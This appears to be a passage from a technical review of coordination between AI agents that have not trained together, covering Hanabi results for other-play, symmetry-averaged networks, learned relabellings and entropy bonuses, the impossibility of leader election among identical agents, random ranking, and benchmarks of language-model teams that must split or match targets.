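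Training with many partners makes it harder to rely on one partner's habits, and resemblance to the image gives separate groups a shared basis for communication. Sketches from larger groups looked more like drawings that a program had made purely to resemble the image, and agents whose sketches looked more like those drawings were easier for strangers to understand. Success with strangers rose much more slowly when many senders shared a single receiver, or many receivers a single sender. The sketches still looked highly abstract to people. All the groups used the same type of network and the same images, so some of what they had in common may have come from this shared design.

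## Hanabi: a card game with five interchangeable colours

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and use hints to tell each other about their cards. Players can use a hint to share a fact, like revealing the pet in the cat-or-dog game, or as a signal in a private code, like the light in that game. Because hints can be used in both ways, researchers have made Hanabi the main test for methods of coordinating with strangers.

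### The rules and the 120 relabellings

The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and one 5. The team builds one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5, and scores a point for every card on the stacks, so the highest score is 25. On each turn, a player does one of three things:

- play a card, which costs the team one of its three lives if the card doesn't fit on a stack;
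- discard a card, which earns back a hint token; or
- spend a hint token to point out all the cards of one colour, or of one number, in a partner's hand.

A team that loses all three lives "bombs out", and most researchers score that game as 0. Hayler and colleagues note that hints are scarce, so players try to convey more than the literal fact. For example, the hint "this card is red" might also mean "play it now".

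The five colours are interchangeable because each has the same ten cards and follows the same rules. Rearranging the colours in the same way across the deck, the stacks and the hints leaves the game unchanged. There are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 ways to do this, including leaving every colour in place. The numbers are not interchangeable, because a 1 has to be played before a 2. The positions in a player's hand are not interchangeable either, since in the usual software a new card always enters at the same end.

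A team can use the colours as a code. For example, two players with five cards each could match each colour to a card position, so that a "red" hint means "play your first card" and a "blue" hint means "play your second". As with any code of five interchangeable signals, strangers understand a given hint one time in five.

A team has only three lives, so even rare misunderstandings can lose the game. In the human games that Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) published with their *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, two-player games lasted about 65 turns on average. Going through the deck takes 40 plays and discards, so roughly 24 turns were hints. Suppose each of 24 hints has the same chance of leading to a lost life, and nothing else goes wrong. If the chance is 1%, the team almost never loses all three lives. At 5% it loses them all in 12% of games, at 10% in 44%, and at 20%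 in 89%.

### Other-play in Hanabi

Hu and colleagues tested other-play on two-player Hanabi in 2020. They started from the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), which was then the strongest self-play method for the game, and added other-play by shuffling the colours separately for each player. Some models also had the auxiliary task of predicting, during training, whether a card was playable, safe to discard or unknown.

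They trained 12 models with each method, using three random seeds for each of four network designs, and paired every model with the 11 others.

| Training method | Self-play score | Cross-play score | Cross-play without the worst model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 3.02 |
| SAD with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 | 18.28 |
| SAD with the auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 | 21.09 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 | 22.49 |

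Newer methods have since scored higher, but these results are still informative because all four methods produced excellent teams, and the difference between them showed only when players changed partners. In one pair of SAD models, one player hinted the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", but the other took it to mean "play your second card".

Most of the missing points came from games that ended early. *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Muglich, Schroeder de Witt et al., 2022) reports that the SAD models bombed out in 87% of their games with partners they hadn't trained with, and the models with other-play in 31%. If those games were scored as 0, the SAD models averaged about 20 points in the games they finished, and the other-play models about 22.

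Hu and colleagues also recruited 20 people from a board game club who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each played one game with an agent trained using both other-play and the auxiliary task, and one game with a published self-play agent. For each shuffle of the deck, one person played with the first agent and a different person played with the second.

People averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The other-play agent did better on 15 of the 20 shuffles, tied on two and did worse on three. Teams that bombed out in this test kept their points, whereas the usual rule scores those games as 0. Teams bombed out in 45% of games with the other-play agent and 85% with the self-play agent, so under the usual rule the averages could not have exceeded 13.75 and 3.75.

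### Failures that the colours do not explain

These results give a reason to doubt that tied colours caused the failures. The auxiliary task relabels nothing, yet on its own it raised the cross-play score more than other-play did. Hu and colleagues' explanation is that the task encourages agents to act on solid information about their cards. This leaves less room for private codes, whether or not they use colours.

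Other-play alone added 12.8 points and the auxiliary task alone added 15.1, for a total of 27.9. The gap between the SAD models' self-play and cross-play scores was only 21.5 points, so the two remedies must have prevented some of the same failures. We therefore can't work out from the table exactly how much of the gap came from colours.

Some of the surviving conventions clearly did not depend on which colour a player named. One model trained with other-play used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card". A partner who takes every colour hint to mean "play your first card" will misunderstand it. Both rules treat all the colours alike, so swapping colours cannot turn one rule into the other, and other-play cannot expose the conflict. The same is true of repeating and switching in the two-round lever game.

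### Networks that treat the colours alike

The colour explanation could still hold if other-play did not fully remove the preferences between colours. Other-play randomly repaints the games but leaves the agent to learn that the colours are equivalent. Muglich, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues built this equivalence into the network itself.

Let π(a | τ) be the probability that a policy takes action a after seeing τ, and let G be a set of relabellings. They replace the policy with an average:

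S(π)(a | τ) = (1/|G|) Σ_g π(g(a) | g(τ))

Here |G| is the number of relabellings, and the sum runs over every relabelling g in G. The program feeds the network the same situation under each relabelling, translates each output back into the original colours, and averages the results. The agent acts on this average.

The result respects the symmetries if G is a group, meaning that applying one of its relabellings after another always gives a relabelling in G. Repainting the cards beforehand with a relabelling from G then only changes the order in which the network processes the repaintings, so the average stays the same.

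Averaging removes a preference between colours but does not supply a good policy. Suppose the network has learned a code in which each of the five colours stands for a position in the hand. When the agent is told "red", the five repainted copies of the network receive five different colours as input and choose five different cards. The averaged agent therefore plays each card with probability one fifth, and the team will soon lose all its lives.

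Running 120 copies of a network, one for each permutation of the colours, took too much computation, so the experiments used smaller groups of permutations. If we arrange the colours in a ring, these groups are its five rotations, or those five plus its five reflections. Some arbitrary conventions can survive with these smaller groups, such as "hint the next colour round the ring", which every rotation leaves unchanged.

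The method can improve agents that have already finished training. The table shows cross-play scores before and after averaging over the ten relabellings.

| Training method | Score before | Score after | Bombed out before | Bombed out after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 2.52 | 3.61 | 87% | 82% |
| Independent Q-learning | 10.53 | 13.62 | 39% | 33% |
| SAD with other-play | 15.32 | 16.48 | 31% | 25% |
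| Off-belief learning | 23.77 | 23.89 | 0.6% | 0.2% |

Averaging doesn't change a fully symmetric policy, so the improvement for other-play shows that its agents still preferred some colours to others. The defender's reply was therefore partly right, but averaging recovered only 1.2 of the 8.6 points these agents lost when playing with strangers. Off-belief learning, which discourages arbitrary meanings of every kind, had almost nothing left to gain.

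Training new agents on the ten relabellings and then averaging them gave a cross-play score of 16.08, about one standard error above ordinary other-play. These agents bombed out in only 20% of games but averaged about 20 points in the games they finished, compared with 22 for ordinary other-play.

### Expected return symmetries

If many conventions conflict for reasons other than colour, a wider class of relabellings might help. It could include the swap from an earlier two-round game, which changes when the players score a point but not their total score.

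Muglich and colleagues define this idea formally in *Expected Return Symmetries*. Let Π* be the set of policies with the best self-play score among those that choose actions with probability proportional to e^(value/α). A relabelling φ is an expected return symmetry if φ(π) is in Π* for every π in Π*, meaning that it turns each of the best conventions into one that is equally good.

An ordinary symmetry preserves the score of every policy, so it also meets this condition. An expected return symmetry need not be an ordinary one, because it may change what happens during the game as long as the best policies still do equally well. Without the slight randomness in the policies, a relabelling could do anything in situations that good players never reach.

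An agent can learn these relabellings without a list of the game's symmetries. For Hanabi, each agent did the following:

1. Train six policies by self-play.
2. Pick two actions at random and swap them.
3. Train a network to relabel what the players see, so that the six policies still score well after the swap.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for 64 swaps, and keep the 11 relabellings that best preserve the score.
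5. Train new policies with other-play, using these 11 relabellings.

The two-player game has 20 actions: playing any of five cards, discarding any of five cards, hinting any of five colours, and hinting any of five numbers. Two actions can be swapped in 190 ways, and most of these swaps involve actions of different kinds, such as hinting red and hinting 3.

Muglich and colleagues compared groups of five agents, all trained with independent PPO, a standard learning method.

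| Training method | Self-play score | Average cross-play score | Median cross-play score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent PPO | 24.04 | 4.02 | 0.12 |
| With other-play on all 120 colour relabellings | 23.81 | 8.61 | 8.14 |
| With other-play on 11 learned relabellings | 23.74 | 21.64 | 22.03 |

This is stronger evidence against the colour explanation than the 2020 results. The plain agents lost 20 points with unfamiliar partners, and using every true symmetry of the game recovered fewer than 5, while 11 approximate relabellings recovered almost 18. Averaging the other-play agents over the colour relabellings after training raised their median only from 8.14 to 8.70, so imperfect training with the colours was not the main problem.

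The size of the colour effect depends on the learning method. Other-play averaged 15.32 with SAD but 8.61 with independent PPO. The learned relabellings also depend on the self-play policies used to find them, so they might miss conventions that a different learning method produces.

The method works in a two-round game with three levers, where five agents each recovered exactly the six ways of rearranging the levers. It fails with two levers, because no relabelling of the kind it searches for turns repeating a lever into switching levers.

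In Overcooked V2, a harder version of the kitchen game, the learned relabellings raised the average cross-play score from 6.7 to 15.8, but the self-play score fell from 162 to 28. The gap between the two scores narrowed mostly because agents played worse with their own partners.

### How an entropy bonus can make every run agree

Forkel and colleagues found a much simpler way to get high cross-play scores in Hanabi. They used independent PPO and increased its entropy bonus, the reward for spreading choices more evenly. Leaving aside the discounting of later payoffs, the theory behind this concerns training that moves the policy in the direction

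∇J(π) + α E[ Σ_t ∇H(π_t) ]

J is the average payoff, H(π_t) is the entropy of the players' choices at time t, and α is the size of the bonus. ∇ stands for the direction of steepest increase.

The theorem states that every game has a finite threshold for α. Above it, there is exactly one policy at which this direction is zero, so that training comes to rest. That policy respects every symmetry of the game, and training reaches it from any starting point. The proof runs roughly as follows:

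1. If payoffs had no influence, the entropy bonus would push every choice towards equal probabilities, and training could come to rest only there.
2. When α is very large, the payoffs are a small disturbance. They move the resting point slightly but don't split it into several.
3. Far from that point, the bonus outweighs the payoffs and pulls the policy back, wherever it started.
4. Applying a symmetry to the resting policy must give another resting policy, since the game is unchanged. There is only one, so the symmetry leaves it as it was.

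The theorem applies to policies stored as a table, with separate probabilities for every history of the game. It also assumes that training follows the exact direction continuously. An earlier version of the paper also claimed that training in separate, noisy steps would almost surely reach the same policy. In an erratum, Forkel and colleagues report a mistake in that part of the proof that they have not been able to repair. They still believe the claim, but they have proved only that if training in steps converges above the threshold, it converges to this policy.

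The bonus in this formula rewards players for spreading their choices in the situations they meet, but not for steering the game towards situations with more choices. Many researchers use an objective that rewards both, and the theorem is false for that objective. The earlier game has two tied actions, which give a payoff of 2 for a match, and a safe third action. Suppose a payoff of 2 now leads to an extra round with ten worthless actions. Players can gain a lot of entropy in that round, so a larger bonus gives them a stronger reason to reach it by settling on one of the tied actions.

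### Results for two to five players

Hanabi has far too many histories for a lookup table, so Forkel and colleagues used neural networks, which the theorem does not cover. After training, each agent takes its most probable action. The results table compares a small bonus of 0.01 with a larger one, which was 0.08 for five-player games and 0.05 for games with fewer players. In cross-play, every player comes from a different training run.

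| Players | Self-play, small bonus | Cross-play, small bonus | Self-play, larger bonus | Cross-play, larger bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

With two players, the larger bonus barely lowers the self-play score and nearly eliminates the gap between self-play and cross-play scores. The cross-play score of 24.45 is higher than the 24.30 of the best earlier methods, even though the agents had no list of symmetries and no auxiliary task. A second network design, which processes public and private information separately, did even better, scoring 24.55 with three players and 23.59 with five.

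With the small bonus, scores fall sharply as players are added. One misunderstanding can harm the whole team, and a team of N players has N(N − 1)/2 pairs who might misunderstand each other. As a rough model, suppose each pair is compatible with the same probability and a single incompatible pair ruins the game. The two-player scores imply a probability of 15.45/24.51, or about 0.63. The model predicts 6.2 points for three players, 1.5 for four and 0.2 for five. The real scores fell even faster at first. Hand size and other things also change with the number of players, so the extra partners may not be the only cause.

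The two-player score of 15.45 is uncertain. Another set of four runs with the same settings averaged 22.78 in cross-play, probably because more of those runs settled on compatible conventions. The larger bonus gave 24.48 in the second set, almost the same as before. The average benefit for two players may be much smaller than nine points, but the larger bonus makes the result far more consistent. For three or more players, the gaps are too large for a lucky set of runs to explain.

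### Where a large entropy bonus fails

In Yokai, Forkel and colleagues found that the gap between self-play and cross-play closed only when the bonus was so large that the agents could no longer learn the game effectively. The agents were then fully compatible because they all played equally badly. The version of the cat-or-dog game in which revealing reduces the reward by 8 has the same problem on a smaller scale.

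A large bonus can also prevent an arbitrary choice between tied actions without teaching the agent to avoid them. In another of the paper's examples, two players earn 3 if they both take action 1 or both take action 2, 2 if they both take action 3, and 0 if their actions differ. Strangers should take action 3, because choosing at random between the first two earns only 1.5 on average. But a large bonus makes the training partner choose almost evenly among all three, so each of the first two actions earns about 1 and action 3 earns about 0.67. Training therefore ranks the tied actions above action 3. An agent trained this way would also ignore the 0.9 lever in the lever game.

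The right bonus size also depends on other settings. Independent PPO uses a second network, called a critic, to estimate future payoffs. If the critic overrates one of two tied options, the agent learns to prefer it. When Forkel and colleagues made training rely more on the critic, the same bonus of 0.05 gave cross-play scores of 16.18 and 7.94 instead of 24.48. When they made it rely on the critic as little as possible, self-play and cross-play scores both fell to 14.96. Networks with no memory of earlier turns also needed a much larger bonus before their runs agreed.

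### Agreement between runs and play with people

A high cross-play score shows that separate runs of one method have learned compatible policies, but not that people, or agents trained in another way, would understand them. If every run learns the same policy, the runs will be compatible however strange its conventions are, just as twelve copies of a single self-play agent would score about 24 with one another.

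Hu and colleagues' self-play agent scored 20.99 with agents that differed only in their random seed but averaged 9.15 with people, so a high score with such agents may not carry over to human partners. Wolski and colleagues' comparison of different versions of the training code does not address this problem, because all their agents used other-play.

Dizdarević and colleagues built a larger test using artificial stand-ins for human players, which they call human proxies. They collected 101,096 two-player games and 46,525 three-player games from hanab.live, a website for playing Hanabi. The players followed the H-group conventions, strategies the site's community has developed over time.

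The researchers first trained networks to imitate these games. In three-player games, these networks scored 0 about 71% of the time when they played with one another. Further training by self-play, with a penalty for departing from the imitated behaviour, reduced this to 0.27%. In two-player games, the finished proxies correctly predicted 63% of the moves people made in games not used for training.

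Each agent in the table played 1,000 two-player games with the proxies. The last row gives the proxies' scores with one another.

| Partner of the human proxies | Average score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning | 21.04 | 22 |
| Other-play | 13.91 | 19 |
| Independent PPO | 10.16 | 14 |
| Human proxies | 22.76 | 23 |

Other-play's median is much higher than its average because many games went well and others ended at 0. In three-player games, other-play averaged 12.87, compared with 6.34 for independent PPO and 20.86 for the proxies. Off-belief learning did well without any human data, but it scored nearly three points below the 23.76 it reached in cross-play among its own runs. The test predates Forkel and colleagues' results, so it doesn't show how their agents would do.

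Knowing the partner's conventions made a large difference. An agent trained to respond to proxies that imitated the full set of human games scored 22.59, almost as much as the proxies themselves. An agent that learned only from the 1,858 published two-player games scored 19.41. Dizdarević and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-R1, a language model from early 2025 that has since been replaced by much stronger ones. In 100 two-player games, it averaged 5.43 when given a plain description of the situation and 9.91 when also told the H-group conventions. With three players, adding the conventions hardly changed its score.

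The proxies represent one community with its own conventions, and members of a board game club may play quite differently. Dizdarević and colleagues left games between people and the proxies to future work. *The Convention Gap* (2026) also concludes from earlier studies that scores among AI agents do not necessarily predict cooperation with people.

People also find it hard to play with strangers. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) describes an experiment in which people played Hanabi with unfamiliar partners under random usernames. Some partners were experts with more than 500 hours of play, and others were agents trained using human games. Across the whole range of players, the agents scored higher than the experts. When the partner was another expert, the human experts scored clearly higher than the agents, though each group contained few games. Many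 advanced players mostly play with people they know, and they discuss and refine their strategies between games.

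## Identical agents that must choose differently

Hanabi partners fail when they use different conventions, but partners can also fail because they are too much alike. In the splitting game, for example, two players score 1 point only if they press different buttons. Researchers call it the XOR game, after the logical operation "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two statements is true.

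Choosing differently is no harder than matching for players with separate policies, because one can learn to press A and the other B. The two games differ in difficulty when both players follow the same policy. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen, 2026) describes this arrangement, called parameter sharing, as standard for teams of similar agents, because training one network takes fewer resources than training many.

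If the shared policy is deterministic, meaning it involves no chance, two copies that observe the same thing press the same button and score 0. More training doesn't help, because this is true of every deterministic policy. If the policy presses A with probability p, the copies differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most one half. In the matching game, the same two copies would score 1 every time by always pressing A.

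Hayler and colleagues mention a video from 2024 in which two Waymo self-driving cars meet at a narrow passage and each tries to let the other go first. Yielding works well with human drivers who push ahead, but causes deadlock when both cars follow the same rule.

### Angluin's impossibility result

Dana Angluin proved in 1980 that talking doesn't help the two agents agree who presses what if they are identical and deterministic. She studied leader election, in which identical processors exchange messages until exactly one of them declares itself the leader. Two agents who could elect a leader could also solve the XOR game, since the leader could press A and the other agent B.

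Itai and Rodeh, in *Symmetry Breaking in Distributed Networks*, retell her argument with four processors in a ring. It follows the pairs that sit opposite each other:

1. All four processors start in the same state and run the same program.
2. Suppose that at some step, opposite processors are in the same state. They then send the same messages. They also receive the same messages, because their neighbours are opposite each other too.
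3. Two processors with the same program, state and messages move to the same new state.
4. Opposite processors therefore stay in the same state forever. If one declares itself the leader, so does the one opposite.

The argument assumes that the processors act in step. In practice, small differences in timing might lead them to choose differently, but a program that has to work every time cannot rely on this.

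Distinct identities avoid the problem, because processors that each have their own number can all follow the rule "the highest number leads". The shape of the network can also help. For example, three processors in a line have a unique middle one. *The Topology of Randomized Symmetry-Breaking Distributed Computing* (2021) cites a result that generalises this example to networks with two groups, where each processor has a link to every processor in the other group. Such a network can elect a leader exactly when the sizes of the two groups have no common factor greater than 1.

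Identical agents can also choose differently by tossing coins, because their results can differ. If two players toss coins until their results differ, the chance that they still match after ten rounds is about one in a thousand. But *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020) points out that no random method can guarantee that agents elect a leader within a fixed time. If one could, a programmer could write any one set of tosses into the program in advance and get a deterministic method, which Angluin's result rules out.

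Larger teams don't need many more attempts. In Itai and Rodeh's method for processors in a ring, each of the a remaining processors becomes a candidate with probability 1/a. A single candidate becomes the leader. If there are several, only they continue, and if there are none, all a processors try again. The average number of attempts is 2 with two processors and approaches 2.44 as the ring grows, although each attempt takes longer in a larger ring because messages have to travel around it.

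The processors must know the size of the ring. *Leader election*, a chapter of lecture notes, explains that otherwise the two halves of a ring of six might get the same coin tosses, and each half could then elect a leader as if it were a complete ring of three.

### How the number of targets affects splitting and matching

Now let N agents each pick one of K targets at random, with equal probability. The first agent can pick anything. The second avoids the first agent's target with probability 1 − 1/K, the third avoids both earlier targets with probability 1 − 2/K, and so on. The chance that all N agents pick different targets is therefore

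(1 − 1/K) × (1 − 2/K) × … × (1 − (N − 1)/K)

The chance that they all pick the same target is 1/K^(N−1), as in the lever game.

| Targets (K) | 2 agents differ | 2 agents match | 4 agents all differ | 4 agents all match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.094 | 0.016 |
| 8 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0.41 | 0.002 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.94 | 0.000001 |

Adding targets makes it easier for agents to split and harder for them to match, while adding agents makes both harder. The probability of splitting follows the same formula as the birthday problem, in which two people in a group of 23 are more likely than not to share a birthday, even with 365 possible days. To keep the chance of a collision steady, the number of targets has to grow roughly with the square of the number of agents.

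Identical agents that must choose different targets in a single step, without communicating, do best by choosing each target with equal probability. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) prove this for any number of agents in *Theory of Scene*. With two agents, the chance of a collision is the sum of the squared probabilities of the targets, which is smallest when the probabilities are equal.

If identical agents must match rather than differ, and they share names for the targets, they can match every time by all picking the first one. Two agents must either match or differ, so any change in their shared policy that raises the chance of one lowers the chance of the other by the same amount. Identical agents therefore need to know which task they face.

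### Ranking agents by random numbers

Patil and colleagues used randomness to give identical agents different roles. At every step, each agent draws a random number between 0 and 1 and broadcasts it to the team. Each agent then uses the shared network to choose an action, ignoring teammates with lower numbers. The agent with the highest number decides from the task alone, while the agent with the lowest takes all its teammates into account. Because the agents process different information, they can choose different actions.

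The splitting formula shows why this works so well. Suppose each agent draws a string of b random bits instead of a number. There are 2^b possible strings, so the chance that all the agents draw different ones equals the chance of splitting among 2^b targets. Two agents who choose between two buttons at random collide half the time. If they first exchange random ten-bit strings, they draw the same string in only one game in 1,024 on average. Patil and colleagues prove that solving the game with N agents and N actions is equivalent, in this sense, to agreeing on an order by sharing random bits.

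They compared the method with several others. The table gives success rates when agents choose according to their learned probabilities.

| Method | 2 agents, 2 actions | 3 agents, 3 actions | Trained with 2 agents, tested with 3 (3 actions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Fixed order of agents | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.44 |
| Six other methods | 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

The scores of 0.5 and 0.22 match the formula's values for random picks. When agents instead took their most probable action, the six other methods scored 0, as one would expect from Angluin's result. The method with a fixed order succeeds because each agent's place in the order distinguishes it from the others, but someone has to assign the places, and deciding who goes first is the same problem of getting identical agents to choose differently.

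When Patil and colleagues replaced the ranking with noise from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, the success rate fell back to 0.5. The ranking helps because all the agents know the same order and can use it to divide the actions among themselves.

In the last column, random ranking never succeeds, which is worse than picking at random. A likely reason is that two agents can learn a rule such as "the higher number takes action 1 and the lower takes action 2", which doesn't cover an agent whose number is in the middle. The method did transfer between team sizes in a task where agents had to spread out over landmarks. Agents trained in teams of four performed well in teams of two to eight, perhaps because their positions gave them more information about who should go where.

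Training also becomes harder as the team grows. With five agents and five actions, random play succeeds only 3.8% of the time, so the agents rarely receive a reward to learn from. Patil and colleagues could not get training to converge at that size, even with extra rewards for partial progress.

Random ranking settles which agent takes which role, but the agents still need a convention about what each role does. Copies of one network share that convention automatically, but agents from separate training runs may not. If each run is equally likely to teach the agent with the higher number to press A or to press B, agents paired across runs would average one half, the same as without the ranking. Patil and colleagues tested only agents that shared a network.

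Some tasks don't need randomness. In a game where agents collected food that reappeared at random places, the method did about equally well without the ranking, because the agents were already in different positions. In a simplified version of the combat game StarCraft, the ranking lowered the win rate in the training scenario from 100% to 83%. But in a larger battle, without further training, agents with the ranking won 50% of the time and those without it never won.

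### Language models that must both split and match

Yuan and colleagues studied the problem in teams of language models. Their test, DivvyBench, gives two agents eight targets and ten steps to take them all. At each step, the agents choose at the same time and cannot send messages. Some targets are light, and the team gets one only if exactly one agent picks it. Others are heavy, and both agents must pick the same one. (Yuan and colleagues call the light targets "Competitive", but the agents still share a single score.)

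The agents were two copies of the same model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, with identical instructions except that one was labeled "Leader" and the other "Follower". Each method below was tested 150 times on each version of the task. The mixed version has four targets of each kind.

| Method | All light (split) | All heavy (match) | Mixed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the most useful action | 40.7% | 96.7% | 56.7% | 64.7% |
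| Choose what stands out | 47.3% | 42.0% | 50.0% | 46.4% |
| Reject arbitrary conventions | 57.3% | 66.7% | 36.0% | 53.3% |
| Predict the partner, then respond | 72.7% | 86.7% | 54.0% | 71.1% |
| Read the role and the task | 99.3% | 100% | 99.3% | 99.6% |

Agents that simply chose the most useful action tended to pick the same target. Heavy targets require this, but with light ones the agents collided, changed their choices in the same way, and collided again. The labels alone didn't help, because "Leader" doesn't specify which targets belong to the leader.

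Predicting the partner is harder when the partner reasons the same way. If each agent expects the other to take the red ball, both reach for the blue one and collide, so both predictions are wrong. With light targets, the agents predicted their partner's choice correctly only about 30% of the time, and seeing the partner's earlier choices didn't improve their accuracy. With heavy targets they were right more than 90% of the time, but agents that made no predictions already did better there. When several targets seemed equally good, the agents could predict different ones and then go to different targets.

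Yuan and colleagues also tried raising the model's temperature setting, which makes its output more random. This made the agents choose differently on some steps, but it also made them fail more often to choose the same action when they had to.

### Adding roles and a reading of the task

The method in the last row is called Theory of Scene. Before acting, each agent writes down whether the work is already divided between the roles and what each target requires. The prompt then gives a rule for each case. If a target needs both agents, both take the first such target in a standard order, such as list order. If a target needs only one agent, they divide the targets by role. With four light balls left, for example, the Leader might take the first and the Follower the second.

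Both the task-reading step and the roles affect success. When Yuan and colleagues removed the task-reading step, the success rate in the mixed version fell from 99.3% to 18.0%. To test the roles, they kept the full method and changed only the labels. The table gives success rates with light targets.

| Labels | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7% | 12.7% | 11.3% |
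| "A0" and "A1" | 92.7% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| "Leader" and "Follower" | 100% | 99.3% | 99.3% |

At temperature 0, the model always takes its most probable output, so identical agents behave almost deterministically. Without labels, they succeeded in 1 of 150 attempts. When the targets were heavy, every attempt succeeded, with or without labels.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that randomness cannot replace a difference between the agents. This holds for the temperature settings they tested, but choosing uniformly at random would have worked far better. Two agents who chose this way among the remaining light targets would clear all eight in the minimum of four steps with probability 7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2, or about 0.27. Within ten steps, they would succeed about 98% of the time, compared with 72.7% for the agents that predicted their partners.

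The same agents would finish the heavy version only about once in 1,800 attempts. If they instead took the first heavy target on a shared list whenever one remained, and otherwise picked at random with equal probability among the light ones, they would succeed 98% of the time with light targets, always with heavy ones, and 95% of the time in the mixed version, all without roles. Raising a model's temperature falls short of this because its choices remain concentrated on a few options. Roles still save time, since agents picking at random would need 5.7 steps on average to clear the light targets, while agents that divide them perfectly need four.

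Theory of Scene also depends on a convention, because its prompt gives both agents instructions for dividing the work. When Yuan and colleagues paired agents using it with a partner that simply chose the most useful action, the pairs still succeeded 97.3% of the time. But that partner was the same model given the same list, so it probably had similar tendencies. When both agents used the method but ran on different models, they succeeded 98% to 100% of the time, depending on the model.

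In a harder test, the two agents received the same targets in different orders. Agents that chose the most useful action almost never finished the heavy version, since each went for the first target on its own list. Theory of Scene still succeeded in 92% of attempts with a shuffled list, often because both agents sorted the names alphabetically. In the mixed version, its success rate fell to 81%.

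The improvement was smaller in a version of Overcooked. Teams using Theory of Scene served 1.67 times as many dishes as the agents that chose the most useful action, compared with 1.49 times for the best method based on prediction. The recipe already specifies the order of the work, so the agents have less to settle.

### Conventions among language models

Language models can form conventions without a designer supplying them. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) reported this for whole populations of models in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*. Yuan and colleagues object that a convention about who takes which target is useful only once the agents know they must choose different targets.

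Hayler and colleagues tested whether two copies of a model could form a convention during play. In a ten-round version of the cat-or-dog game, the first player pressed one of two buttons, and hidden wiring determined which signal the second player saw. Neither player knew the wiring, so they could not agree on a code in advance, but they could learn one by trial and error. The highest possible total was 100, and revealing the answer every round gave 50. Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 82 and GPT-5.2 averaged 77, so both used earlier rounds to build a code.

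They did worse when they had only one round and had to rely on a habit. Telling a model that its partner is an identical copy should help if the model consistently favors one code. But when Hayler and colleagues told GPT-5.2 this, the share of rounds in which it revealed the pet fell from about 75% to about 5%. In the rest, it switched the light on for both cats and dogs, which gave its partner no information. Two smaller models also revealed the pet less often. Gemini 3 Pro consistently used "on" for cat and could coordinate with itself.

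Newer models are not reliably better. GPT-5.6 Sol revealed the pet far less often than GPT-5.2, though Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 revealed it more often when they reasoned for longer.

Hayler and colleagues also used a game in which two agents must cross a fragile bridge. If both are on it for more than one turn in a row, it collapses and they lose 1,000 points. They also lose 1 point every turn. One agent therefore has to wait while the other crosses, but the rules don't determine which agent crosses first. Pairs of Grok 4.1 Fast agents lost 20 points or more, which counted as failure, in 14% of games.

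Adding the instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions and reversible roles raised the failure rate to 30% but improved the average score from −150 to −16. None of the 50 games can have ended in a collapse, since a single one would have lowered the average by 20 points. The agents had become safer but slower, because each waited for the other to step onto the bridge.
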